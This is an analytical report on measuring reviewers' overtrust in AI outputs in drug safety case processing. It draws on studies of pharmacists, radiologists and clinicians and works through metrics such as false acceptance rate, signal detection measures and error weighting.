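There is much better evidence about the opposite error, rejecting a right pill, because each group made 240 decisions on right pills that the AI advised rejecting. Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 5.4% of right pills. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting one, they did so 18.8% of the time with black-box advice and 13.8% with the confidence display, so the advice does seem to have changed people's minds.

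The pharmacists followed wrong advice of either kind about 19% of the time in the black-box group and 14% in the other (their false acceptance rates). Some would have made the same mistakes unaided, so the advice caused only some of these errors. Both groups were still more accurate overall than pharmacists working alone (94.2% and 93.1%, against 91.3%), even though nearly a fifth of the advice was wrong.

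The results may mean that pharmacists believe a warning more readily than an all-clear, but two vials per person are too few to tell. Lester and colleagues describe pharmacists as risk-averse, and rejecting a vial is the cautious choice. If safety reviewers behaved the same way, a wrong "serious" label would mislead them more easily than a wrong "non-serious" one, which would be preferable to the reverse.

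Eye tracking from the same sessions suggests why the pharmacists resisted most of the bad advice. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when AI help was on screen, it drew between 19% and 26% of the pharmacists' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. But the pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled vial as many times as they did without the AI, and they spent longer on the two photographs when the advice was wrong. Black-box users took 9.28 seconds when the AI wrongly advised rejecting a correct pill, compared with 6.33 seconds when it rightly advised rejecting an incorrect one. Many of them apparently noticed a conflict and looked again, which took about three seconds. Looking again may take a safety reviewer longer, since it can mean opening a three-page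 attachment.

### Radiologists rating mammograms

Assessing how suspicious a mammogram looks takes more judgment than checking a pill's imprint, and wrong advice was far more damaging in the best-known experiment on reading mammograms.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews experiments on how AI affects clinical reasoning. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

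Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The three groups therefore followed at most about 80%, 75% and 55% of the wrong suggestions. The true rates may be a little lower, since a radiologist can reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without AI suggestions.

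The gap between the novices and the most experienced readers was less than 3 percentage points when the suggestions were correct and nearly 26 points when they were wrong. A manager who saw only the results with correct suggestions would have thought the groups about equally good and would not have known which readers were vulnerable to wrong ones.

Professionals may follow wrong AI advice partly because they see it before making their own decision. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap. Their accuracy fell by only 4.8 percentage points overall, and 9.6 points among students, when the AI was wrong, and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. Lester and colleagues also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether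 it was right or wrong, if they saw its advice only after an initial decision. The tasks are too different to say how much the order matters. But in case processing, the software has usually filled in the field before the reviewer opens the case, so the order in drug safety looks more like that in the mammogram experiment.

Explanations may not help reviewers spot bad AI suggestions. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians. In drug safety, the explanation is more likely to be a written rationale from a language model. CIOMS warns that such rationales give no direct access to the model's internal computation, and that a plausible explanation for a wrong output may make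 some users more likely to accept it.

All these experiments tested visible but wrong advice, but a missing alert can mislead too. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The sample is tiny, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, this experiment comes closest to the situation where a tool highlights suspected adverse events in a narrative but leaves one unmarked.

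The problem may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI system or to a human expert. A second reviewer may therefore fail to correct the first if they can see what the first decided.

### Wrong advice from language models

Most of the older experiments used AI that produced a category or a score. Language models produce fluent text about the case, which is closer to what safety reviewers now receive.

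Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Physicians in that group reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified suggestions. The course did not fully protect these physicians from being misled, but the trial cannot show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course.

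More useful evidence comes from real work in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Sebin and Sebin report that reviewers looked back over 1,469 patient encounters in which clinicians had a language model to advise them, and identified actively harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of those 115 encounters (58%), a harmful recommendation appeared in the final documentation.

The 58% is the closest figure here to a false acceptance rate from ordinary practice, and it is much higher than the pharmacists' rate. But it covers only harmful recommendations, which are a narrower category than wrong ones. Some clinicians may also have planned to do the same thing anyway, in which case they agreed with the AI rather than being influenced by it. The figure is still consistent with the study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians missed most of the errors in clinical text.

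The Kenyan tool also fully removed an existing risk in 118 encounters, about as many as those with a harmful recommendation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. So clinicians can let through more than half of the harmful recommendations without a detectable effect on treatment failure. Drug safety reviewers have no outcome they can check that quickly. A wrongly labelled case can delay or weaken a safety signal, and the harm may come months later, to patients nobody can connect to that case.

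### The tool FDA reviewers accepted and the one they didn't

Drug safety itself offers more evidence about reluctance to use AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) reports that FDA's safety reviewers accepted a tool that finds duplicate reports but not one that helps to judge causality.

The reviewers had been finding duplicates by hand with spreadsheets, which was slow. The developers had the tool use the same clinical features that the reviewers already compared, and display the features behind each match. All the reviewers could then try it in their own work during a six-month study. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it and had medium to high confidence in its output. One reviewer said it had saved no time but had found duplicates they would have missed. Several kept their own method and used the tool as a second check.

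The causality tool sorted reports into categories by how likely it was that the drug had caused the event. The developers suggested using it to decide which reports to read first, or to separate reports with enough information for a judgment from those without. Reviewers objected that they would still have to assess every report in the series themselves, so the tool would save little work. They worried that a misclassification could hide an important case. The tool also relied on some features that reviewers didn't use, and left out outside knowledge that they considered, such as what is known about a patient's other medicines. They asked to see its components instead of just its final answer.

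Ball and colleagues explain the difference with the Diffusion of Innovations theory, which holds that people adopt a new idea or technology more readily if it clearly improves on the old method, fits their existing work, is easy to understand and try, and has visible benefits. The duplicate tool did well on these criteria, but the causality tool was complicated and fitted badly into the reviewers' workflow.

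Reviewers may well have been right to reject the causality tool. The paper doesn't report how many correct outputs they turned down, and Ball and colleagues say the algorithms did not perform well enough to be used without expert review. If the expert has to do the full assessment anyway, declining the tool is a reasonable way to save time. The popularity of the duplicate tool also doesn't show that reviewers relied on it appropriately, since confidence ratings don't reveal whether they caught its errors.

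Ball and colleagues note that people can verify a suggested duplicate fairly easily, and that mistakes have smaller consequences than in causality assessment. Wu and colleagues report that duplicate-detection tools can cut manual work by up to 60%. It makes sense to accept a tool whose answers are quick to confirm, but checking the pairs it flags doesn't reveal the duplicates it misses.

Unlike many others, FDA's reviewers could also try a tool for months and keep using their spreadsheets. A case processor at a drug company usually works in the software the company has bought, where the suggested label is already filled in. She may be as sceptical as the FDA reviewers but have no practical way to act on her doubts for every case.

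Two experiments from outside drug safety suggest that professionals also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. In Lester and colleagues' experiment, pharmacists given black-box advice rejected only 0.8% of the correct pills that the AI advised them to accept, while those who saw the confidence display rejected 5.9%. The display seems to have made them more cautious about good advice as well as bad. Goh and colleagues gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult diagnostic cases. According to Sánchez, the median reasoning score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources only, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have prompted the model badly, but the trial did not test either explanation.

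### How far the results carry over

The experiments used far more errors than a good tool makes. The pharmacists' model was normally right 98.46% of the time, but the researchers overrepresented its mistakes in the test, presumably because each pharmacist would otherwise have needed nearly 1,200 checks to see 18 errors. The simulated mammogram tool was wrong on 30% of the test images, and the faulty language model was wrong on half of its cases.

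Sánchez treats the high error rate as a reason not to generalise from the mammogram figures. That must be right for the total amount of harm, since a tool that is rarely wrong can add few wrong cases, however much its reviewers trust it. But people could easily accept a larger share of the errors at work than in the laboratory, because a reviewer who hasn't seen a wrong label for weeks has less reason to be suspicious than a participant who keeps getting bad advice. This is only a plausible guess, though, given the mixed results of the face-matching studies.

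Some drug safety tools are less accurate than that. The coding system ALIGN is wrong 10% to 13% of the time, often enough for a reviewer to see errors every day. That is not far from the study in which the pharmacists received bad advice 18% of the time.

Large trials of real AI tools show that AI can improve results overall even if professionals sometimes follow its wrong advice, as they do in laboratory studies. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Presumably these radiologists were about as likely to follow wrong advice as the ones who rated the 50 mammograms, but their tool was right often enough that this didn't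 matter much. No comparable trial has shown whether drug safety tools are right often enough.

The laboratory figures probably understate how often drug safety reviewers follow wrong AI advice, because the working conditions differ. The pharmacists worked for about an hour in a quiet room, knowing that researchers would score them. They also had to rate their trust in the advice after each of the hundred AI-assisted checks, which kept reminding them to think about it. Safety reviewers have a queue, interruptions and no such prompts. On the other hand, some participants may have taken less care than they would at work because no patient's safety was at stake, which would make the figures too high. The Kenyan figure is the only one from people doing their normal jobs, and it is among the higher figures.

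The kind of error also matters. The pharmacists saw mistakes that a real model had made on real photographs, which is a strength of that experiment. Dratsch and colleagues chose the wrong categories themselves, so these may have been more or less believable than a real product's errors. Neither experiment included the mistake that seems most dangerous in case review, a narrative that reads well but omits a fact. The pharmacists and radiologists could also see the original image throughout. This protected most of the pharmacists, who could settle the question with a second look, but not most of the radiologists, who still had to make a judgment after looking again.

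This suggests different guesses for different steps of case processing. Checking a patient's age or a dose against a source that is open beside it is close to the pharmacists' task, so a false acceptance rate under one in five is a sensible starting assumption. Coding an event falls between checking pills and reading mammograms, because the dictionary and the reporter's words are easy to consult but choosing between two similar terms takes judgment.

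Causality assessment looks more like the mammograms, and it may be worse. Wu and colleagues found in their pilot that the language model agreed well with human reviewers on clear cases but was overconfident in what they call the "muddled area" between those cases. Experts presumably disagree most there too, so a false acceptance rate for this step would be hard to define, let alone borrow from radiology.

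None of the experiments is a good match for a wrong "non-serious" label on a case with a long attachment. A reviewer who reads the whole attachment should usually get the label right, as the pharmacists did with their photographs. But she might not read it, and the pharmacists never had to open anything. Their 19% is therefore probably too low for this task. The Kenyan 58% may be nearer, but that is a guess based on a different profession using a different kind of tool.

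## Which measurements reveal overtrust, and which mislead?

A company that wants to measure overtrust among its own reviewers, rather than use a figure from studies of pharmacists or Kenyan clinicians, has to know whether each reviewed AI output was right and whether the reviewer accepted it, which gives four possible results.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct acceptance | False override |
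| AI wrong | False acceptance | Correct override |

Overtrust appears in this table as false acceptances, and needless suspicion as false overrides. Raw counts of either depend on how many cases the team handled and how good the tool was, so it is better to use rates:

- False acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- False override rate = right outputs overridden ÷ all right outputs
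- Error rate after review = (wrong outputs accepted + right outputs overridden) ÷ all outputs

The earlier formula, e × f, multiplies the share of AI outputs that are wrong (e) by the false acceptance rate (f), so it leaves out false overrides. If g is the false override rate, the full error rate after review is ef + (1 − e)g. This works for a label with two values, such as seriousness. With dictionary codes, a reviewer can also replace one wrong code with another, and the company has to add those cases to the total.

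### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose that two teams each review the same 10,000 AI seriousness labels, of which 300 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overridden | 240 | 60 |
| Right labels overridden | 97 | 277 |
| Override rate | 3.37% | 3.37% |
| AI errors that survive | 60 | 240 |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 80% |
| False override rate | 1.0% | 2.9% |
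| Error rate after review | 1.57% | 5.17% |

Both teams changed 337 labels, so their override rates are identical. But Team A missed 60 of the AI's errors, while Team B missed 240. Team B also changed 277 correct labels to wrong ones, leaving 517 wrong labels, compared with 300 from the AI alone.

Software can calculate the override rate without anyone knowing the right answers, which makes the rate convenient but also means it cannot show overtrust on its own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. For the two teams here, 337 overrides could have left anywhere from 37 to 637 wrong labels.

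An override rate is informative if the company knows the AI's error rate from another source. If 3% of labels are wrong and a team overrides only 0.5%, it must be missing at least five of every six errors, even if every override is correct. A sudden change in the override rate, which a control chart can detect, is also a reason to look closer.

Checking the overrides is a useful next step and takes little work, since there are only 337. About 71% of Team A's were warranted, against 18% of Team B's. This check would show that most of Team B's overrides were unwarranted, but a team that made only ten overrides, all correct, would score 100% while missing 290 errors. To find false acceptances, somebody has to examine labels that the reviewers accepted, or plant known errors.

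Overall accuracy is another poor guide when the tool is good, because it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who recognised a good output from one who accepted it without checking. A team that accepted all 10,000 labels unread would be right 97% of the time, which beats Team B and is less than two percentage points behind Team A. Accuracy is nonetheless a common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 16 of them reported the accuracy of final decisions.

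A combined score can even rise when people get no better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall score alone might have led someone to conclude that explanations help people spot bad advice.

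### Sensitivity and bias

A team can always lower its false acceptance rate by overriding more AI outputs, right or wrong. The signal detection measures from the face-matching research help distinguish this from real skill. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

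*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulas to study how people take AI advice, and calls the criterion, c, "response bias". For a reviewer, H is now the share of correct outputs that she accepts (one minus the false override rate), and F is the false acceptance rate. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

A reviewer with a d′ of zero accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A negative c means she leans towards accepting outputs, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them.

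Team A accepts 99% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. The corresponding z values are 2.33 and −0.84, so d′ is 3.17 and c is −0.74. Team B accepts 97.1% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones, with z values of 1.90 and 0.84, so d′ is 1.06 and c is −1.37.

Team B accepts labels more readily than Team A, but its larger problem is that it can barely tell which labels are wrong. If a manager told Team B to be more suspicious, and this changed c but not d′, the team would have to override about 4,000 of the 9,700 correct labels to lower its false acceptance rate to Team A's 20%. A warning about automation bias would therefore mostly produce extra work. Team B needs better information, more time with the source documents, or a clearer grasp of the seriousness criteria.

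The two measures can also show too little trust. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets, four of them medical, covering more than 41,000 decisions. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better just by taking more of its advice. In another, on whether book reviews were positive or negative, both the people and the AI were accurate and the people's bias was already close to neutral, so changing how much they trusted the AI would hardly have helped. They would have needed a large gain in sensitivity to match an arrangement in which a second person settles disagreements between the AI and a first person who hasn't seen its answer.

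If 97% of labels are right, it is sensible to lean towards accepting them, so a negative c is a problem only when it is too far below zero.

Neither measure shows how many cases end up wrong, because neither accounts for how common AI errors are. Both are also unstable when there are few errors to count. A reviewer who catches all five wrong labels she is shown has an F of zero and therefore an infinite d′. Analysts usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count, but five labels still provide little information. The formulas also assume that right and wrong outputs vary equally in how convincing they look, which may not be true of a tool that makes several kinds of error.

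### Judgments before and after the AI output

A false acceptance shows that a wrong output got past the reviewer, but not that the AI influenced her.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording two judgments. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes her own. They ignore the cases where the first answer and the AI agree on being right or wrong, since nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. The remaining cases give two measures:

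- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong AI advice ÷ all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Someone who always knew when to follow the advice and when to keep their own answer would score 1 on both. One minus relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that people changed after receiving wrong advice. Of these figures, it is the closest to what people usually mean by being misled.

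Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on about 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Relative AI reliance was 30% when participants saw only the AI's answer and 39% when the software also highlighted the words behind it. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The highlighting seems to have made people more willing to accept good corrections without making them much more willing to accept bad ones, although the increase in relative AI reliance only just reached statistical significance. An overall agreement rate would have mixed the two effects.

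Older, simpler measures don't separate overtrust from justified trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them: the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. If a physician puts the chance that a drug caused an event at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.2. Whether the physician should have moved that far depends on whether the AI was right, which the calculation doesn't include.

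The best example with professionals comes from skin medicine. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could move their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures. The 5,352 judgments came out like this:

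| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |

Of the 1,115 judgments made with wrong advice, 625 (56%) ended up wrong. Using that 56% as a false acceptance rate would overstate overtrust, because 543 of the 625 judgments were already wrong before the dermatologist saw the advice. In the 569 cases where a dermatologist started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer 82 times (14%).

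The dermatologists' bigger problem was rejecting correct advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although the AI was right on 79% of the pictures.

These figures probably understate the AI's influence somewhat. Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong for every lesion, so a dermatologist who started undecided and then adopted the AI's wrong answer appears in the last row, as though the advice had made no difference.

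The plain false acceptance rate is the right measure of safety, because it makes no difference to a patient who later takes the drug whether the AI misled the reviewer into accepting a wrong label or the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone. A company deciding what to fix also needs to know how many of these errors reviewers would have made without the AI, since hiding the AI output until later will not prevent those.

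This before-and-after design has a serious limitation in drug safety. It can show how reviewers resolve a conflict between their own view and the AI's, but not how often they skip forming a view. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can form their own prediction about each case and that they consult the AI before deciding, and remarks that reliance is hard to conceive of otherwise. A reviewer who clicks "accept" without opening the attachment has formed no prediction. If the company makes her record one first, she has to read the attachment, and the behaviour it wanted to measure disappears. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a judgment before showing the AI's, whereas case-processing software usually fills in the answer from the start.

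Overtrust can also be measured by comparing a group that reviews cases with the AI's labels to a group that reviews the same cases without them. Berger and colleagues did this for the experiments that hadn't recorded people's judgments before they saw the AI's advice. Suppose the AI wrongly labels a case "non-serious", and 90% of the unaided reviewers call it serious but only 60% of those who saw the label do. The label appears to have misled 30% of reviewers, or about a third of the 90% it could have misled. The comparison can't show whether any single reviewer overtrusts the AI, and it needs enough people in each group to make the difference meaningful, which a small safety department may not have.

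### Asking reviewers about trust

Questionnaires are cheaper than any of these methods, but they measure attitudes, and a reviewer who dislikes a tool can still overtrust it. Küper and colleagues gave their dermatologists a five-item trust scale, with statements such as "I believe in the system". The answers explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. (The paper also reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but those figures look like correlation coefficients mislabelled as shares of variance, since the paper's own test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.) *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link between participants' stated reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), but that still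 leaves about 82% of the variation unexplained.

The direction of the effects is more useful than their size. Dermatologists who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's good corrections but also abandoned more of their own right answers. In signal detection terms, this pattern is consistent with a difference in bias. If so, a trust questionnaire only weakly measures a reviewer's readiness to accept outputs and doesn't measure her ability to tell good ones from bad. Raees and Papangelis reach a similar conclusion in their review, though nearly all the experiments they covered tested laypeople.

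Another problem in drug safety is that the reviewer's employer reads the answers, and few people will admit to their employer that they don't check their work. It might be better to ask what evidence reviewers use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who drew on the underlying evidence reported less reliance on the AI. But the company doesn't need to ask reviewers to find out whether they open the source documents.

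### The reference standard

All the rates above depend on knowing which outputs were wrong. The hardest part of the measurement is getting the reference standard, the answers used to judge the outputs.

The safety database is the worst source to use, even though it already holds a confirmed label for every case, because the reviewers being assessed supplied those labels. If a company scores the AI against them, every error that a reviewer accepted counts as a correct output, so the false acceptance rate is always zero. Teams A and B would both appear to have a tool that is 96.63% accurate and reviewers who never accept an error.

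CIOMS allows old human decisions as a reference standard, but only after someone clarifies the definitions behind them and removes decisions made under outdated rules. For new reference standards, it recommends written guidelines and several assessors on at least part of the material, preferably blind to the AI model under test.

This is feasible for seriousness. Whether the man with the migraine tablet spent two nights on a ward is a matter of fact, and the doctor's form records it. The assessor has to work from that form, because anyone who scored the case from the narrative would mark the wrong label as correct. Some cases will need a rule, such as how to count a night in an emergency department, and the company should write it before scoring starts.

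Even a good reference standard can inflate the measured false acceptance rate when AI errors are rare. If the reference is wrong on a random 1% of cases, 97 of the 9,700 labels that the AI got right would count as AI errors. Team A rightly accepted nearly all of these labels, so its measured false acceptance rate would be about 39% when the true rate is 20%. The remedy is to have someone recheck every apparent false acceptance before counting it, about 155 cases in this example.

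Other steps have more than one defensible answer. CIOMS notes that several dictionary terms may fit a reporter's words, and that it may be unfair to score a neighbouring term as an error. The reference for a coding task should therefore be a set of acceptable codes. Organisations also differ in how sure they want to be that two reports are duplicates, and one organisation may sensibly use a looser standard when a person will check each pair than when software will delete one of the reports.

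Causality is the worst case, because experts disagree on the answer in about two cases in five. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem outside drug safety, in work on eye images by Krause and others, where the same AI reading could be an error or a correct answer depending on which expert was asked. In causality assessment, the right answer can also change as other cases come in, so it is fair to score a reviewer only against what was known when she made the judgment.

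A company could score only the cases where a panel of experts agrees. That makes scoring clear-cut, but it excludes ambiguous cases, where a confident AI output may be most persuasive. The company could instead count an output as wrong only if it falls outside the range of the panel's answers. If three experts say "possible" and two say "probable", either answer is accepted and "unlikely" is counted as wrong.

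For the rest, it may make more sense to measure influence than error. A test could show half the reviewers an AI output of "possible" and the other half "unlikely" for the same report. If their judgments follow the category they were shown, they are relying on the AI, and the test can detect this without anyone having to settle the true category. It would not show whether relying on the AI was a mistake, but an expert judgment that changes with an arbitrary label adds little to that label.

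### Scoring a summary

A summary has no single correct version, and common automatic scores don't solve this problem. CIOMS lists several, including BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, and BERTScore, which compares their meaning. These scores can stay high when a summary changes "was admitted" to "was not admitted", because nearly everything else still matches. CIOMS also mentions checking whether key items from the source are preserved in the output, which is much closer to what a safety reviewer needs.

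In practice this means a checklist, which for the man with the migraine tablet might contain the drug and dose, the four days between the first tablet and the confusion, the recovery after he stopped taking it, his other medicines, any relevant normal test results, and the two nights on the ward. Someone has to write the list from the source documents before seeing the summary, because a list made from the summary would miss any fact the summary left out.

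The checklist lets evaluators score each fact instead of the whole document. Suppose it has 12 facts, the AI's summary omits two, and the reviewer restores one of them. The AI's omission rate is 2 in 12, and the reviewer's false acceptance rate for omissions is 1 in 2. Scoring by document would count the reviewer's edit as an override, just as it would if the reviewer had only moved a comma and missed both omissions.

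Invented statements need a separate count from omissions because they can't be listed on a checklist in advance. The assessor marks each statement in the AI's summary that the source does not support, then counts how many remain in the version the reviewer approved. Combining the two counts into one score would hide which kind of error a reviewer tends to miss, and reviewers who miss omissions need different help from those who miss inventions.

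CIOMS still regards human evaluation as the gold standard for generated text, although it is slow. Some checklist items will be open to dispute, but two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a summary mentions the hospital stay than on whether it is good.

### Weighting errors by consequence

The comparison between Teams A and B gave all wrong labels equal weight, although missing a serious case usually does more harm than labeling a non-serious case as serious.

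Suppose that 100 of the AI's 300 errors were dangerous because they labelled serious cases "non-serious", while the other 200 labelled non-serious cases "serious". Team A corrected all 200 needless "serious" labels but only 40 of the dangerous errors. Team B's 60 correct overrides all fixed dangerous errors. Suppose also that every false override by either team changed a correct "non-serious" label to "serious".

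| Wrong labels after review | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases marked "non-serious" | 60 | 40 |
| Non-serious cases marked "serious" | 97 | 477 |

The error totals are still 157 for Team A and 517 for Team B, and Team A still has the lower error rate, the lower false acceptance rate and the higher d′. But Team A missed 20 more serious cases than Team B. If one missed serious case does as much harm as w needless "serious" labels, the weighted totals are 60w + 97 for Team A and 40w + 477 for Team B. These are equal when w is 19, so Team B is preferable if a missed serious case is more than 19 times as bad as a needless label.

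The simplest protection is to calculate the false acceptance rate separately for each label. For wrong "non-serious" labels, it is 60% in Team A and 40% in Team B. For wrong "serious" labels, it is 0% in Team A and 100% in Team B. False overrides should also be separated by label. If Team A's 97 false overrides had instead changed correct "serious" labels to "non-serious", they would have been the team's most harmful mistakes, although they have nothing to do with overtrust. Measures such as the F1 score hide these differences because, as CIOMS points out, F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight.

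Weights also determine how suspicious a reviewer should be. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best response criterion depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome, and a person who works with a classifier should use a different criterion for each of its answers. If p is the chance that a "non-serious" label is wrong, accepting it has an expected loss of p × w and changing it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Changing it is better whenever p is above 1/(1 + w), which is 5% when w is 19. For a "serious" label the losses are reversed, and the reviewer should be at least 95% sure that it is wrong before changing it. In practice, she can also open the attachment to check, which will usually be the best choice for a doubtful "non-serious" label.

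Safety physicians have to choose w, because the data can't determine it. They may want several values, since a missed death is worse than a missed overnight hospital stay, and a serious, unexpected case matters more than one already covered by the product information. They should choose before they see the results, because in this example moving w from 18 to 20 changes which team looks better.

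## How can a change in reliance be followed over time?

Suppose that Team A, which used to change 3.37% of the AI's seriousness labels, changes only about 2.2% a year later. Its manager wants to know whether the reviewers have stopped checking. The override rate can't tell her, because it depends on the share of labels that are wrong (e), the false acceptance rate (f) and the false override rate (g):

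override rate = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)g

At the start, Team A's AI got 3% of labels wrong (e), and its reviewers accepted 20% of the wrong labels (f) and overrode 1% of the correct ones (g). If a new model makes half as many errors and the reviewers work as before, the override rate falls to 2.2%. It also falls to 2.2% if the model stays the same but the false acceptance rate (f) triples to 60%. Per 10,000 labels, the reviewers accept 30 AI errors in the first case and 180 in the second.

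The cases may also have become easier. Suppose reviewers change 8% of labels on cases with long attachments and 1% on the rest. If cases with long attachments fall from 30% of the queue to 15%, the overall rate drops from 3.1% to about 2%, even though the model and the reviewers haven't changed.

Staff turnover can have the same effect, because people differ widely in how much they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that, in a pilot of software that drafts clinic notes, the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If one heavy editor leaves a small team, the team's average can fall sharply.

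A fall in checking or editing can have harmless or even good causes. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described learning where their AI tool tends to go wrong, rechecking those findings closely and moving faster through the others. This is sensible until an update changes where the tool goes wrong. Many edits also have little to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of 200 notes, found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details. If a vendor makes its drafts tidier, editing will fall even if reviewers catch as many mistakes as before.

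### What happens to editing as months pass

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows drug safety reviewers' overrides over time. The largest study of a similar question comes from general medicine. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed 1,868 physicians in a US health network from May 2024 to November 2025, as they gained access to Abridge, which drafts notes from recorded consultations. In the raw data, physicians left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged, and this share stayed roughly level. But in a regression that compared physicians with their own first month, the share rose by 4.0 percentage points after 2–5 months and by 10.8 points after 6–12 months.

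Physicians got access to the tool at different times, so in any calendar month some were new to it while others had used it for most of a year. This let Aslim and colleagues adjust for the month in their regression, which largely removed the effect of any software update that reached everyone at once. A drug company could get the same advantage by introducing its tool to one team at a time.

The size of the increase is doubtful, though. For primary-care physicians, the regression gives a rise of 30.5 points, which can't be a simple change in the share of text accepted, because that share was already 80% to 85% when they started. The regression also uses 27,639 observations, but only about 10,000 of them date from after physicians gained access to the tool. It probably counts the earlier months as zero acceptance, in which case some of the apparent growth in reliance only reflects the tool's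 introduction.

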